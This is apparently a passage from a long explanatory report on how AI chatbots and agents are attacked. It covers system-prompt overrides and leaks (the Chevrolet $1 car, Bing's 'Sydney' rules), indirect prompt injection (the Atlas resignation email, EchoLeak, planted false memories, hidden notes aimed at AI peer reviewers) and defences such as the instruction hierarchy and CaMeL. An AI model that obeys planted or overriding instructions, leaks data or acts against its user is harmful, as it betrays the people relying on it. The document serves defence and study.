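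Controlled experiments measure uplift directly. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with access to advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are not the same as chances. If a share *p* of the internet group succeeds and the odds ratio is *r*, the share that succeeds with AI is

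*rp* / (1 − *p* + *rp*)

If 10% of people would have succeeded with the internet alone, multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises this to about 34%. If only 1% would have succeeded, it rises to about 4.5%. Both starting rates are hypothetical. The result is strong evidence that models help novices plan such work, but it measures only writing, and carrying out a good protocol also requires materials, equipment and practical skill.

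A chatbot can also help one person a great deal while adding little to what others could already do. A Chinese-speaking operator with no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria, in the local dialect and in real time. Claude replaced an interpreter and several specialists for the operator. Anthropic thinks the operator was probably a contractor for Chinese state security. If so, the state gained mainly time and money, because it already employs Arabic speakers.

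### Old crimes or new ones

Until late 2025, developers' evidence suggested that chatbots mostly helped criminals commit existing kinds of crime faster. OpenAI found no sign that its models had given hackers new abilities, and described one group linked to Chinese intelligence needs as seeking small gains in efficiency. Even in May 2026, Google said that attackers most often used language models as everyone else does, for research and solving technical problems, and that it had seen no breakthrough in propaganda.

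The evidence that 2026 is different comes mainly from hacking. In the same report, Google announced the first zero-day exploit it believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google inferred the use of AI partly from the code's textbook style and a severity score the model had made up. It alerted the maker and may have prevented the attack. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes another case, in which an attacker used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours.

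Anthropic now argues that people no longer need much skill to carry out sophisticated attacks. But it also says that none of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique. People still choose the targets and decide how to make money from them. In some of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

The two views are easier to reconcile if the main change is in cost. As in FAR.AI's estimates for jailbreaks, the average cost of a success is the cost per attempt divided by the chance of success, and an attack is profitable only if the victim is worth more than that. With a 1% chance of success and $1,000 of skilled labour per attempt, a criminal would attack only victims worth over $100,000. If a model cuts the labour to $50, the threshold falls to $5,000. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic also argues that lower costs make previously marginal targets worthwhile. An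 old crime that becomes twenty times cheaper can reach small businesses, charities and individuals whom professionals used to ignore. The danger would be new to them, even if a security expert saw nothing new in the method.

It is less clear how fully attackers have automated their work. In September 2026, according to Help Net Security, Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Ten weeks later, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived. That post also promotes Google's AI security product, so the company has a reason to describe the change dramatically. Anthropic's cases may understate what is now possible, because only one of them, a case of copying, involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

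## Overriding, leaking and rewriting a chatbot's instructions

Most criminals who use chatbots want the model's abilities, whichever product it is in, but other people target the instructions a company has given its chatbot. Users get the chatbot to disregard or reveal them, and employees can edit them. All three are possible because these instructions, called the system prompt, are only text at the top of the context window, which the model weighs against the text that follows.

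### What a system prompt can enforce

An operator can write "discuss only our cars" in a system prompt, which makes answers about cars much more likely but doesn't guarantee them. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper, compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with the full powers of the operating system, because they often gave an operator's instructions no more weight than a stranger's.

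Newer models do better, but unevenly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a study for the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 499 cases in which a user's request conflicted with the system prompt. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 98.3% of cases, and the open-weight model Qwen 3 235B in only 60.4%. In similar tests without a conflict, the average success rate was 96.6%, so most of the failures were not due to a general inability to follow instructions.

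Models followed limits on subject and opinion 93.8% of the time, but followed a rule against using any tools only 53.2% of the time. An operator can enforce that rule without relying on the model by leaving the tools disconnected. Minimum prices and identity checks also belong in ordinary software, which applies them regardless of what the user writes. A system prompt is better suited to controlling tone and subject matter, where an occasional lapse does little harm.

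Firmer wording helps models keep a rule. When McCauley and colleagues added text telling the model to disregard attempts to override the rule, average compliance with it on direct requests rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Qwen's compliance more than doubled, from 33.1% to 70.6%. A third version also specified a refusal for the model to give, and the average fell to 85.0%. But replies that kept the rule without using that refusal now counted as failures, so the fall doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often.

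### A car for a dollar and a chatbot that swore

In December 2023 someone told the sales chatbot at Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, to agree with anything the customer said, then offered $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe. AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* records the reply: "That's a deal, and that's a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies." Colin Fraser, a data scientist, got the chatbot to treat him as a manager at the dealership. DailyAI's *Chevy dealer's chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* (2023) reports that he got it to cut the price of a smaller car from $18,633 to $17,300 and include dinner and a weekend at a luxury resort.

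According to DailyAI, the dealership had to take the chatbot down. The supplier, Fullpath, had built its chatbots on ChatGPT. The Autopian, a car news site, tested Fullpath's chatbots about a day after the first posts and found them still running but largely restricted to questions about cars. Attempts to connect other subjects to cars failed. The Autopian could not confirm that the screenshots people had posted were authentic.

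The words "legally binding" did not by themselves make the offer binding, since the chatbot was only following terms the user had set. No court appears to have ruled on the offer. A buyer would probably have had a weak case, because American contract law generally doesn't enforce an offer that the other side knows is a joke or an obvious mistake. Customers who believe a policy that a chatbot invented without any tampering, as happened at Air Canada and the software company Cursor, have a better claim to fair treatment.

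In January 2024 a customer of the delivery company DPD got its support chatbot to swear and criticise the company. Fortune (2024) quotes a reply in which the chatbot said it would be as helpful as possible, "even if it means swearing". The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that DPD disabled the AI part of the service and blamed an error after a system update the day before. The company said it had used AI in its chat successfully for years.

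The customer had asked DPD's chatbot to swear, so an update would explain only why it complied. An update could have weakened the chatbot's rules, for example by dropping part of the system prompt or changing the model. The exchange didn't commit DPD to anything, and the main harm was embarrassment.

Both of these chatbots could only write text. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an authorised attack on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, is a model OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in other models. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. Unlike the Chevrolet chatbot, this agent could change the actual price, so a customer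 could have bought the item before anyone checked whether the offer was valid.

### Leaked instructions

In February 2023, the day after Microsoft announced Bing Chat, Kevin Liu got the chatbot to reveal its instructions. Willison (2023) published extracts. The rules told the chatbot not to disclose its internal name, "Sydney", and to decline requests for the rules because they were "confidential and permanent". Those lines were in the context window when the model copied the rules out for Liu. Language models can copy text easily, and a ban on copying is only one of the instructions that influence their output. Wallace and colleagues describe such leaks as easy to produce even when the operator has forbidden them.

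An apparent leak can also be a hallucination. A model's training data includes plenty of instructions for chatbots, so when someone asks for its system prompt, it can produce a convincing one that has little to do with the real text. WinBuzzer (2023) reports early doubts about whether Liu's list was genuine. The doubts eased when another student, Marvin von Hagen, also obtained the instructions, this time by posing as a developer. Microsoft spokesperson Caitlin Roulston then confirmed in The Verge's *These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules* that the rules were real and described them as part of an evolving list of controls.

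Von Hagen's result was good evidence because invented text tends to vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose two attempts produce matching text with probability *a* if the text is genuine, and with probability *b* if the model made it up. A match then multiplies the odds that the text is genuine by

*a* / *b*

If *a* is 80% and *b* is 2%, a match turns even odds into 40 to 1. These numbers are illustrative, and *b* depends heavily on what matches. Two invented prompts could easily share a line about being helpful but would be unlikely to share an odd code name. A match also counts for less if both people used the same wording, or if the chatbot can search the web and find the first leak.

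Researchers can avoid the problem in experiments by writing the system prompt themselves. Wallace and colleagues did this in one test and counted an attack as successful if the model's reply contained more than half of the words in the system prompt.

Custom chatbots had the same weakness. In late 2023 OpenAI let customers build versions of ChatGPT with private instructions and uploaded files, and users soon got many of these chatbots to reveal both. A line asking the model to keep the instructions secret gave builders as little protection as it had given Microsoft.

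How much a leak matters depends on what the prompt contains. Microsoft lost little when people learned that Bing Chat was told to introduce itself only once. But Wallace and colleagues note that system prompts can contain business logic and even passwords, and that knowing a prompt can help someone plan other attacks. Because a single leak makes a password useless, operators should write system prompts on the assumption that users will read them, and keep secrets in software outside the model. For example, when a customer asks about an order, that software can check the customer's login and give the model only that order's record. The model then has no password to reveal and no access to other customers' records.

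Some developers now publish their chatbots' system prompts, as Anthropic does for Claude and xAI does for Grok. Publishing a prompt removes the reason to extract it and lets outsiders see when it changes. xAI began publishing Grok's prompt after someone inside the company changed it.

### Changes from inside xAI

An employee who edits a system prompt can affect every conversation, whereas a user who overrides it normally affects only one. The software puts the same prompt at the start of each conversation, and changing it doesn't require retraining the model, so an edit can take effect with the next message. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, a bad instruction left in place for 16 hours would have been in the context window for about 1.7 billion messages.

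In the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok began giving X users replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, often when they had asked about something unrelated. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt on X without permission, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In its statement, quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated internal policies. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February (The Decoder, 2025).

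When users asked Grok about its behavior, its replies described an instruction to accept the genocide claim as real. That fits xAI's account, but the company didn't publish the altered line, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the replies reflected Grok's actual instructions or were plausible fabrications.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also introduced a review so that employees could no longer change the prompt on their own, and planned to monitor Grok constantly.

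Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had updated Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". But according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed a different change, a code update late on 7 July that had brought old, discarded instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes one of the old instructions, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI said the update had made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones.

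The company stressed that the update was independent of the underlying language model. But according to Maginative, Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve Grok's political problems through the system prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both explanations could be partly right, because an instruction can bring out something a model learned in training, and a new instruction may not be strong enough to suppress it. It is also hard to tell how much the public line and the old instructions each contributed, because they came into use within days of each other.

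The checks introduced in May were poorly suited to the July failure. xAI had published the "politically incorrect" line, but that did not keep it out of use. The old instructions came in through code, which a review of prompt edits may not cover. This time xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. It also said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Like an output classifier, such a filter can block a hateful post whatever caused it.

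### Training models to rank instructions

The main remedy for users' overrides is to train models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy follows its Chain of Command (company, operator, user), with tool results last. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule formally. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let *C*ᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*, counting down from the top. Then

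*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if none is

Suppose an operator sets up a chatbot as a maths tutor and tells it not to give away answers. If a user asks it to speak Spanish, it should give hints in Spanish, which satisfies both instructions. If a user asks for just the answer, the request conflicts with the operator's instruction, so the tutor should ignore it and keep giving hints.

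Wallace and colleagues taught this to GPT-3.5 Turbo with two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. The model learned to answer as if the whole request had come from the highest rank. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise continue. For example, if the system prompt asks for a translation and the user's text contains a command, the model should translate the command. In another of the paper's examples, a car sales chatbot should ignore a demand to sell a car for a dollar.

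The trained model resisted attacks better than a similar model without these examples on all the main tests. The largest gain, 63%, was in protecting the system prompt. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by over 30%, although the researchers had left jailbreaks out of the training. Simply describing the hierarchy in the system prompt worked much less well. The trained model also refused harmless requests more often in two tests designed to provoke such refusals, one of which used innocent questions about the system prompt. The researchers expected powerful attacks to keep working.

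A ranking like this protects an operator from its users but leaves users unprotected from the operator or developer. If someone inside the company makes a bad edit to the system prompt, a model trained to follow that prompt more faithfully will also follow the edit more faithfully. Such training could have made Grok's behaviour in May 2025 worse.

By 2026 OpenAI had made the training examples harder to cheat on. Guo and colleagues used simple rules that a short program could check, such as never revealing a certain number, so the model's score didn't depend on another model's judgement. For each rule, an attacking model wrote a message meant to make the model in training break it, then revised the message after seeing the result. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, so a model that refused everything would lose points.

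The researchers then paid 127 people to attack GPT-5 Mini, with bonuses for success.

| Model under attack | Tasks on which an attack succeeded | Attempts that succeeded | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini before the training | 36.2% | 1.5% | 33 |
| GPT-5 Mini after the training | 11.7% | 0.4% | 52 |
| After the training, with a second check on each reply | 7.1% | 0.2% | 43 |

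The training cut successful attacks by about two thirds, even though people tried harder against the trained model. It also made the model do slightly worse on two measures of how well people like its answers. The model correctly handled conflicts between OpenAI's own instructions and an operator's 86% of the time both before and after the training.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a more detailed ranking, with five levels, and penalises a model more for breaking rules near the top. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains models on more varied conflicts, so that they treat a lower-ranked instruction as material to work on, like the command in the translation example.

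OpenAI's newest models almost never fail its own tests of whether they put higher-ranked instructions first. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override those instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports 99.99% robustness on its tests of this instruction hierarchy, or about one failure in 10,000.

OpenAI trained both models against GPT-Red's attacks and then used GPT-Red to test them, so attackers who use different methods may succeed more often. The 99.99% figure also appears to be an average over single attempts rather than a measure of resistance to a persistent attacker. People who attacked the trained GPT-5 Mini failed on 99.6% of attempts but succeeded on more than one task in nine. Operators also use many other models, and in McCauley and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 235B gave way to the user about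 four times in ten.

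## Instructions hidden in web pages, emails and files

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes a page or message containing instructions for the chatbot, and another person asks the chatbot to read it. That person usually has no idea that anything is wrong. The attacker never opens the chatbot, whereas someone who talks a sales chatbot into offering a car for a dollar types to it directly.

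Greshake and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of this attack, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. They classified the possible threats using ideas from computer security, then tested them on applications they had built and on Microsoft's Bing Chat. They argued that a model which fetches text from anywhere lets strangers affect its users remotely.

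### From planted text to harm

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. The attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. When the agent looks through the inbox, the planted text enters its context window in the same stream of tokens as the user's request. The agent mistakes the text for a genuine instruction and sends the resignation instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

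This was a demonstration. OpenAI's own attacking software found the weakness, and the company used it to strengthen Atlas. *ChatGPTを「AIへのプロンプトインジェクションは防げない」前提で守る方法* (2026), a Japanese report by @IT on a later OpenAI post, says outside researchers used a similar method in 2025. The researchers planted a request for employees' personal details in what looked like a routine work email, then asked ChatGPT to go through the day's messages. ChatGPT followed the request half the time.

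An attack can also make a chatbot give a false answer, which requires no tools. Hidden text in a web page might make it recommend one plumber over the others, and the user would see only a confident recommendation.

The user is the victim here because the agent acts with the user's logins and permissions. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into using its powers on behalf of someone who has fewer. A stranger can send you an email but can't read your inbox or write to your employer in your name, while your agent can do both. David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because engineers can fix this fault in an ordinary program but have no comparable fix for a model.

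Browser developers have long assumed that any web page might be hostile. Eriksen, a specialist whom Fortune (2025) interviewed about AI browsers, said that the content of a page can now shape what these browsers do as well as what they display.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The most serious leaks require a model that has access to private data, reads text an attacker could have written, and can send data out. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If any of the three is missing, an attacker can't use planted text to steal data. For example, a chatbot that reads strangers' web pages but has no access to private data has nothing to leak, and one that reads only its owner's files is unlikely to encounter an attacker's instructions.

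An agent can leak a password even without permission to send email. A web address can carry extra text after the name of the site, and whoever runs the site can read that text in the server's records. The agent only needs to put the password in a web address and open the link, or show the link to a user who then clicks it.

Meta has turned a similar idea into a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a 2026 article by a security vendor, summarises the rule as allowing an agent to do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems and change anything outside itself. The third is broader than Willison's "way out" because it also covers cases like the resignation letter, which did harm without leaking any secrets.

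Companies can sometimes follow such a rule by splitting a job between agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports that guidance from the SANS Institute, a security training body, and Amazon's cloud division recommends this. But an email assistant has all three capabilities from the start, because it reads a private inbox, receives messages from strangers and sends replies. SC Media attributes the risk to the design that makes agents useful, and points out that companies have abandoned agents that were too restricted to do anything worthwhile.

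### EchoLeak

In June 2025 researchers at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. When an employee asks a question, retrieval software finds messages and files that look relevant and puts them in the context window. If one of them was an email from an attacker, instructions planted in it could make Copilot take private information from elsewhere in the window and send it to the attacker's server.

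Reddy and Gujral stress in *EchoLeak* that the attacker only had to send a single email. The attacker didn't need an account on the company's systems, and the victim didn't have to click anything. Microsoft's Copilot had a classifier for prompt injection and a feature that removed suspicious links, but the attack got past both. Willison saw EchoLeak as an extension of data thefts that researchers had already demonstrated in about a dozen products.

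Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it about four months later, in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft says no attacker used it to reach customers' data, Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports. By that account, EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, though on a product that businesses were using every day.

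### False memories and notes to reviewers

Text planted in a chatbot's memory can affect later conversations. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that untrusted content could make ChatGPT save false notes about its user, such as that the user was 102 years old. He then planted a note that made ChatGPT keep sending new conversations to a server he controlled. OpenAI blocked the route he used to extract the data, but at the time untrusted content could still create false memories.

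A false memory is harder to trace than a bad answer. The page that caused it may be long gone when the chatbot first uses the memory, and nothing in the later conversation will look suspicious. Users can read their saved memories and delete the false ones, but only if they think to check.

Some researchers have tried to manipulate peer review by hiding instructions in their papers for AI to review them favourably. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding such instructions in 17 papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. They were in white or tiny type, which a human reviewer would normally miss but a chatbot given the file would read. They were aimed at reviewers who hand the job to a chatbot, and would harm the journal or conference that relies on the review and the other researchers competing for the same places.

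One author defended the hidden notes as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. That is hard to accept when the instruction is to praise the paper, since an instruction to include an odd but harmless word would expose the reviewer without improving the paper's chances. Nikkei Asia found that authors had planted the notes, but did not establish that the notes had changed any review.

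### What Google found on the web

Demonstrations can't show how often criminals use this attack. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) looked for evidence of it in Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion public web pages each month. The researchers searched for phrases common in known attacks, then had Gemini judge the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it seemed out of place on the page, and people checked the results.

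The first step alone would have been useless, because most of the matches were in research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection. A chatbot that refused to read any page containing a well-known attack phrase would struggle to help people learn about prompt injection.

Many of the genuine cases were pranks, such as invisible text telling AI readers to change their tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context. Others tried to get AI systems to recommend their business over competitors', and at least some of that text appeared to come from automated marketing software. Some owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one lured them to a page that never finishes loading.

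Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a site owner's experiment. Several sites had commands meant to make AI assistants delete files on their users' computers, but Google thought the example it examined was unlikely to work. It didn't see significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so this could be a rise from 50 pages to 66 or from 50,000 to 66,000. If that rate continued, the number would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3), but one three-month increase isn't enough to establish a trend.

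The scan also missed most of the places where the best-known attacks have happened. Common Crawl leaves out sites that require a login or block crawlers, which excludes most social media. It also contains no private emails, shared documents or calendar invitations, so the scan could not have found EchoLeak. Because the search began with known phrases, it would probably also have missed an attack written as polite office correspondence, like the one that worked on ChatGPT half the time. The scan counted planted instructions whether or not any chatbot had followed them.

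Another company, Forcepoint, found the same wording on several unrelated sites and took this as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it sees on ChatGPT try to send information from a conversation to a third party, as @IT reports, whereas Google found hardly any such attempts on web pages. Perhaps data thieves prefer email and other channels that a web archive doesn't cover, although OpenAI's observations may also include researchers' tests.

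SC Media judged in 2026 that the threat was still mostly theoretical, in that the most cited examples were demonstrations, and that no company had yet suffered a widely known disaster. Google expects attacks to increase in number and quality, because agents can now do more for an attacker who takes control of one, and attackers can use agents to prepare their attacks more cheaply.

### Training and detection

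Developers train models to ignore instructions in what they read, as part of the instruction hierarchy. To find cases where this training fails, OpenAI built the attacker that discovered the resignation email, a language model that proposes a piece of planted text and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs a copy of the browser agent against the text and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the text and tries again several times before settling on a final version. It improves through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks.

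OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked. Its attacker has an advantage over criminals because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show outsiders. The attacker found attacks that led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, and some strategies that human testers had missed.

Such training can make single attempts fail almost every time. *AI Firewalls Are a Layer Not a Wall* (nate, 2026), a post on the software vendor Zuplo's blog, quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.7. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Retrying alone could explain the difference, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time.

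An indirect attack can also be repeated many times without further effort, because the attacker can publish one page and wait for other people's agents to visit it. If agents read the page a million times, and each reading had an independent 0.1% chance of success, about a thousand users would be affected. In practice the readings aren't independent, since a text that fails on one copy of a model will often fail on the next. But one that works may affect many users before the developer notices.

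The other common defence is a classifier that scans pages and emails before the model reads them. Planted requests can look ordinary, and OpenAI compares recognising them to recognising lies, according to @IT. David C warns against blocking known phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly.

Marking untrusted text as data makes attacks harder, and David C cites Microsoft research on this. But defences that do well against a fixed list of attacks can fail against attackers who adapt to them. In an experiment by Nasr and colleagues, cited by SC Media, human testers got past all 12 of the published defences they faced.

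### Whether anyone can solve it

SQL injection was a serious problem for about two decades before it became rare. David C recalls that the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases but few were protected. Years of break-ins followed before safer software became the default. He fears that businesses are repeating this mistake with language models by building them into most of their applications before thinking about prompt injection, which, unlike SQL injection, may never have a complete fix.

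He advises organisations to assume that some attacks will succeed. If an organisation can't accept what those attacks could do, a language model may be the wrong tool. This is stricter than the usual advice to add more safeguards. He also advises buyers to distrust any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection.

In December 2025, OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams and social engineering, which people have never eliminated either. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". OpenAI still expects that if it can find and fix attacks faster than criminals invent them, the remaining risk will shrink until people can trust an agent as they would a capable, security-aware colleague.

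OpenAI sells agents, and David C advises the people who have to answer for a breach, so the difference in emphasis isn't surprising. They differ less in their design advice than in their tone. @IT reports that OpenAI now thinks of an agent as a customer service worker whom callers will sometimes deceive. Companies don't expect such workers to spot every liar, so they cap the refunds a worker can give to limit the loss from any one lie.

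### Limiting what a deceived model can do

David C recommends a principle from a discussion between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person would be allowed to do. You wouldn't let a stranger who emailed you delete your files, so a model that has just read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to delete them either.

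CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies this idea by building on an earlier pattern that uses two models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the time of a dental appointment in an email and add it to the calendar. The first model receives only this request and writes a short program that searches the inbox, extracts the time and creates the event. The second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the time. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the second model can't carry it out, and the first never receives it.

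The attacker could still supply a false time, and in other tasks a false value could be more dangerous, such as the address the program sends a file to. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that ordinary software checks this origin against a set of policies every time the program uses a tool. The checks don't depend on recognising an attack, so new wording doesn't help the attacker.

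AgentDojo is a set of everyday computer tasks, such as handling email or bank payments, with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. CaMeL's designers, Debenedetti and colleagues, reported that it completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) judges the loss in completed tasks modest, and says CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences: limiting the available tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after it.

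The proof covers actions and the movement of data, but not the truth of an answer. If an email contains lies, a secure assistant can still summarise them faithfully. CaMeL also works best when the first model can plan the whole job in advance. It can't do that for a request such as "do whatever my landlord's email asks", because the instructions are in the untrusted text. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, strong guarantees are difficult because the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, a flexible general programming language, and a purpose-built language would be safer. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* deals with groups of agents, where text planted in one agent's database can travel to another agent in an ordinary-looking message.

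SC Media reported in 2026 that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL. But in May 2026 Microsoft added a related design, FIDES, to its Agent Framework, a kit programmers use to build agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that FIDES labels every piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and that the labels follow the content from one tool to the next.

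Systems of this type usually combine labels cautiously. If an agent produces a result from inputs 1 to *n*,

*trust*(result) = min( *trust*₁, …, *trust*ₙ )

*secrecy*(result) = max( *secrecy*₁, …, *secrecy*ₙ )

so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted, and one private input makes it private. A company might then forbid the agent to send private results to anyone the user hasn't named, or to take important actions on the basis of untrusted ones. These hypothetical requests show what such rules would cost.

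| Request | Labels on the material | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise today's news | Untrusted, public | The agent writes the summary, which may repeat a false claim |
| Send my tax return to my accountant | Trusted, private | The agent sends it, because the user chose the recipient |
| Pay the invoice that came this morning | Untrusted, private | The software blocks the payment or asks the user, because a stranger supplied the account number |

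The third request is reasonable, and most such invoices are genuine. The rule interrupts all of them because it does not distinguish fraudulent invoices from genuine ones.

### Muse, Dots and Gemini

The personal agents that companies launched in 2026 have access to private data, read untrusted content and can take actions, because the service they offer depends on all three. Their designers rely heavily on limits outside the model. Sheasha (2026) says in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed its agent on the assumption that it may be under attack. Each user's Muse has its own cloud computer, divided into two isolated parts, one for the agent and one for classifiers and other security software. The agent never handles the user's real credentials, so planted text can't make it reveal them, though such text might still make it misuse a connected account.

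Everything Meta's AI agent Muse sends to the outside world goes through a separate system called Sentinel. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Dots: a protected workspace for each one, rules that users can write themselves, and a separate check before the agent acts. The check matters because the agent might not follow a written rule. Purchases through ChatGPT's own wallet require the user's approval and a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* notes that Dots can also make approved purchases with cards saved on shops' websites, and advises users to set the same spending rule for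 both payment methods.

Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes fixed rules on which links its agent may open and what it may pass to them, and explains that they exist because no detector catches every attack. Before the agent changes anything on a website, a second model compares the proposed action with the user's original request and the steps so far. It can stop the agent and require confirmation even if the user has chosen to "always allow" that site.

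OpenAI also checks links, which is meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a web address. The company says the check doesn't guarantee that the page at that address is trustworthy.

Most of these systems fall back on asking the user, which works only if the user reads the question. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that people who must approve many actions start approving them without looking. In September 2026, for example, an outside researcher found a flaw in Muse that let a malicious web page reach the files on a user's cloud computer. The user first had to ask Muse to open the page, then press "allow" on a security notice, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. Meta then made the warning clearer.

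Meta pays researchers for such reports, up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. By November it had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings of all kinds, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. One researcher earned $90,000 for a web page that got Muse to take actions its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says its classifiers now detect the original attack and 100 variations on it, but eWEEK notes that nobody outside the company has confirmed this and that Meta gave no false-alarm rate.

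In 2025, OpenAI advised Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible and to give it narrow tasks. It specifically discouraged asking the agent to review emails and take whatever action is needed, because such broad requests make it easier for planted text to steer the agent. Nine months later the company launched Dots, which are hard to use within that advice because they take on continuing responsibilities and look for ways to help without being asked.

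## Why chatbots make things up

A chatbot can mislead its user even when nobody has tampered with anything it reads. In November 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek replied "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots said it didn't know.

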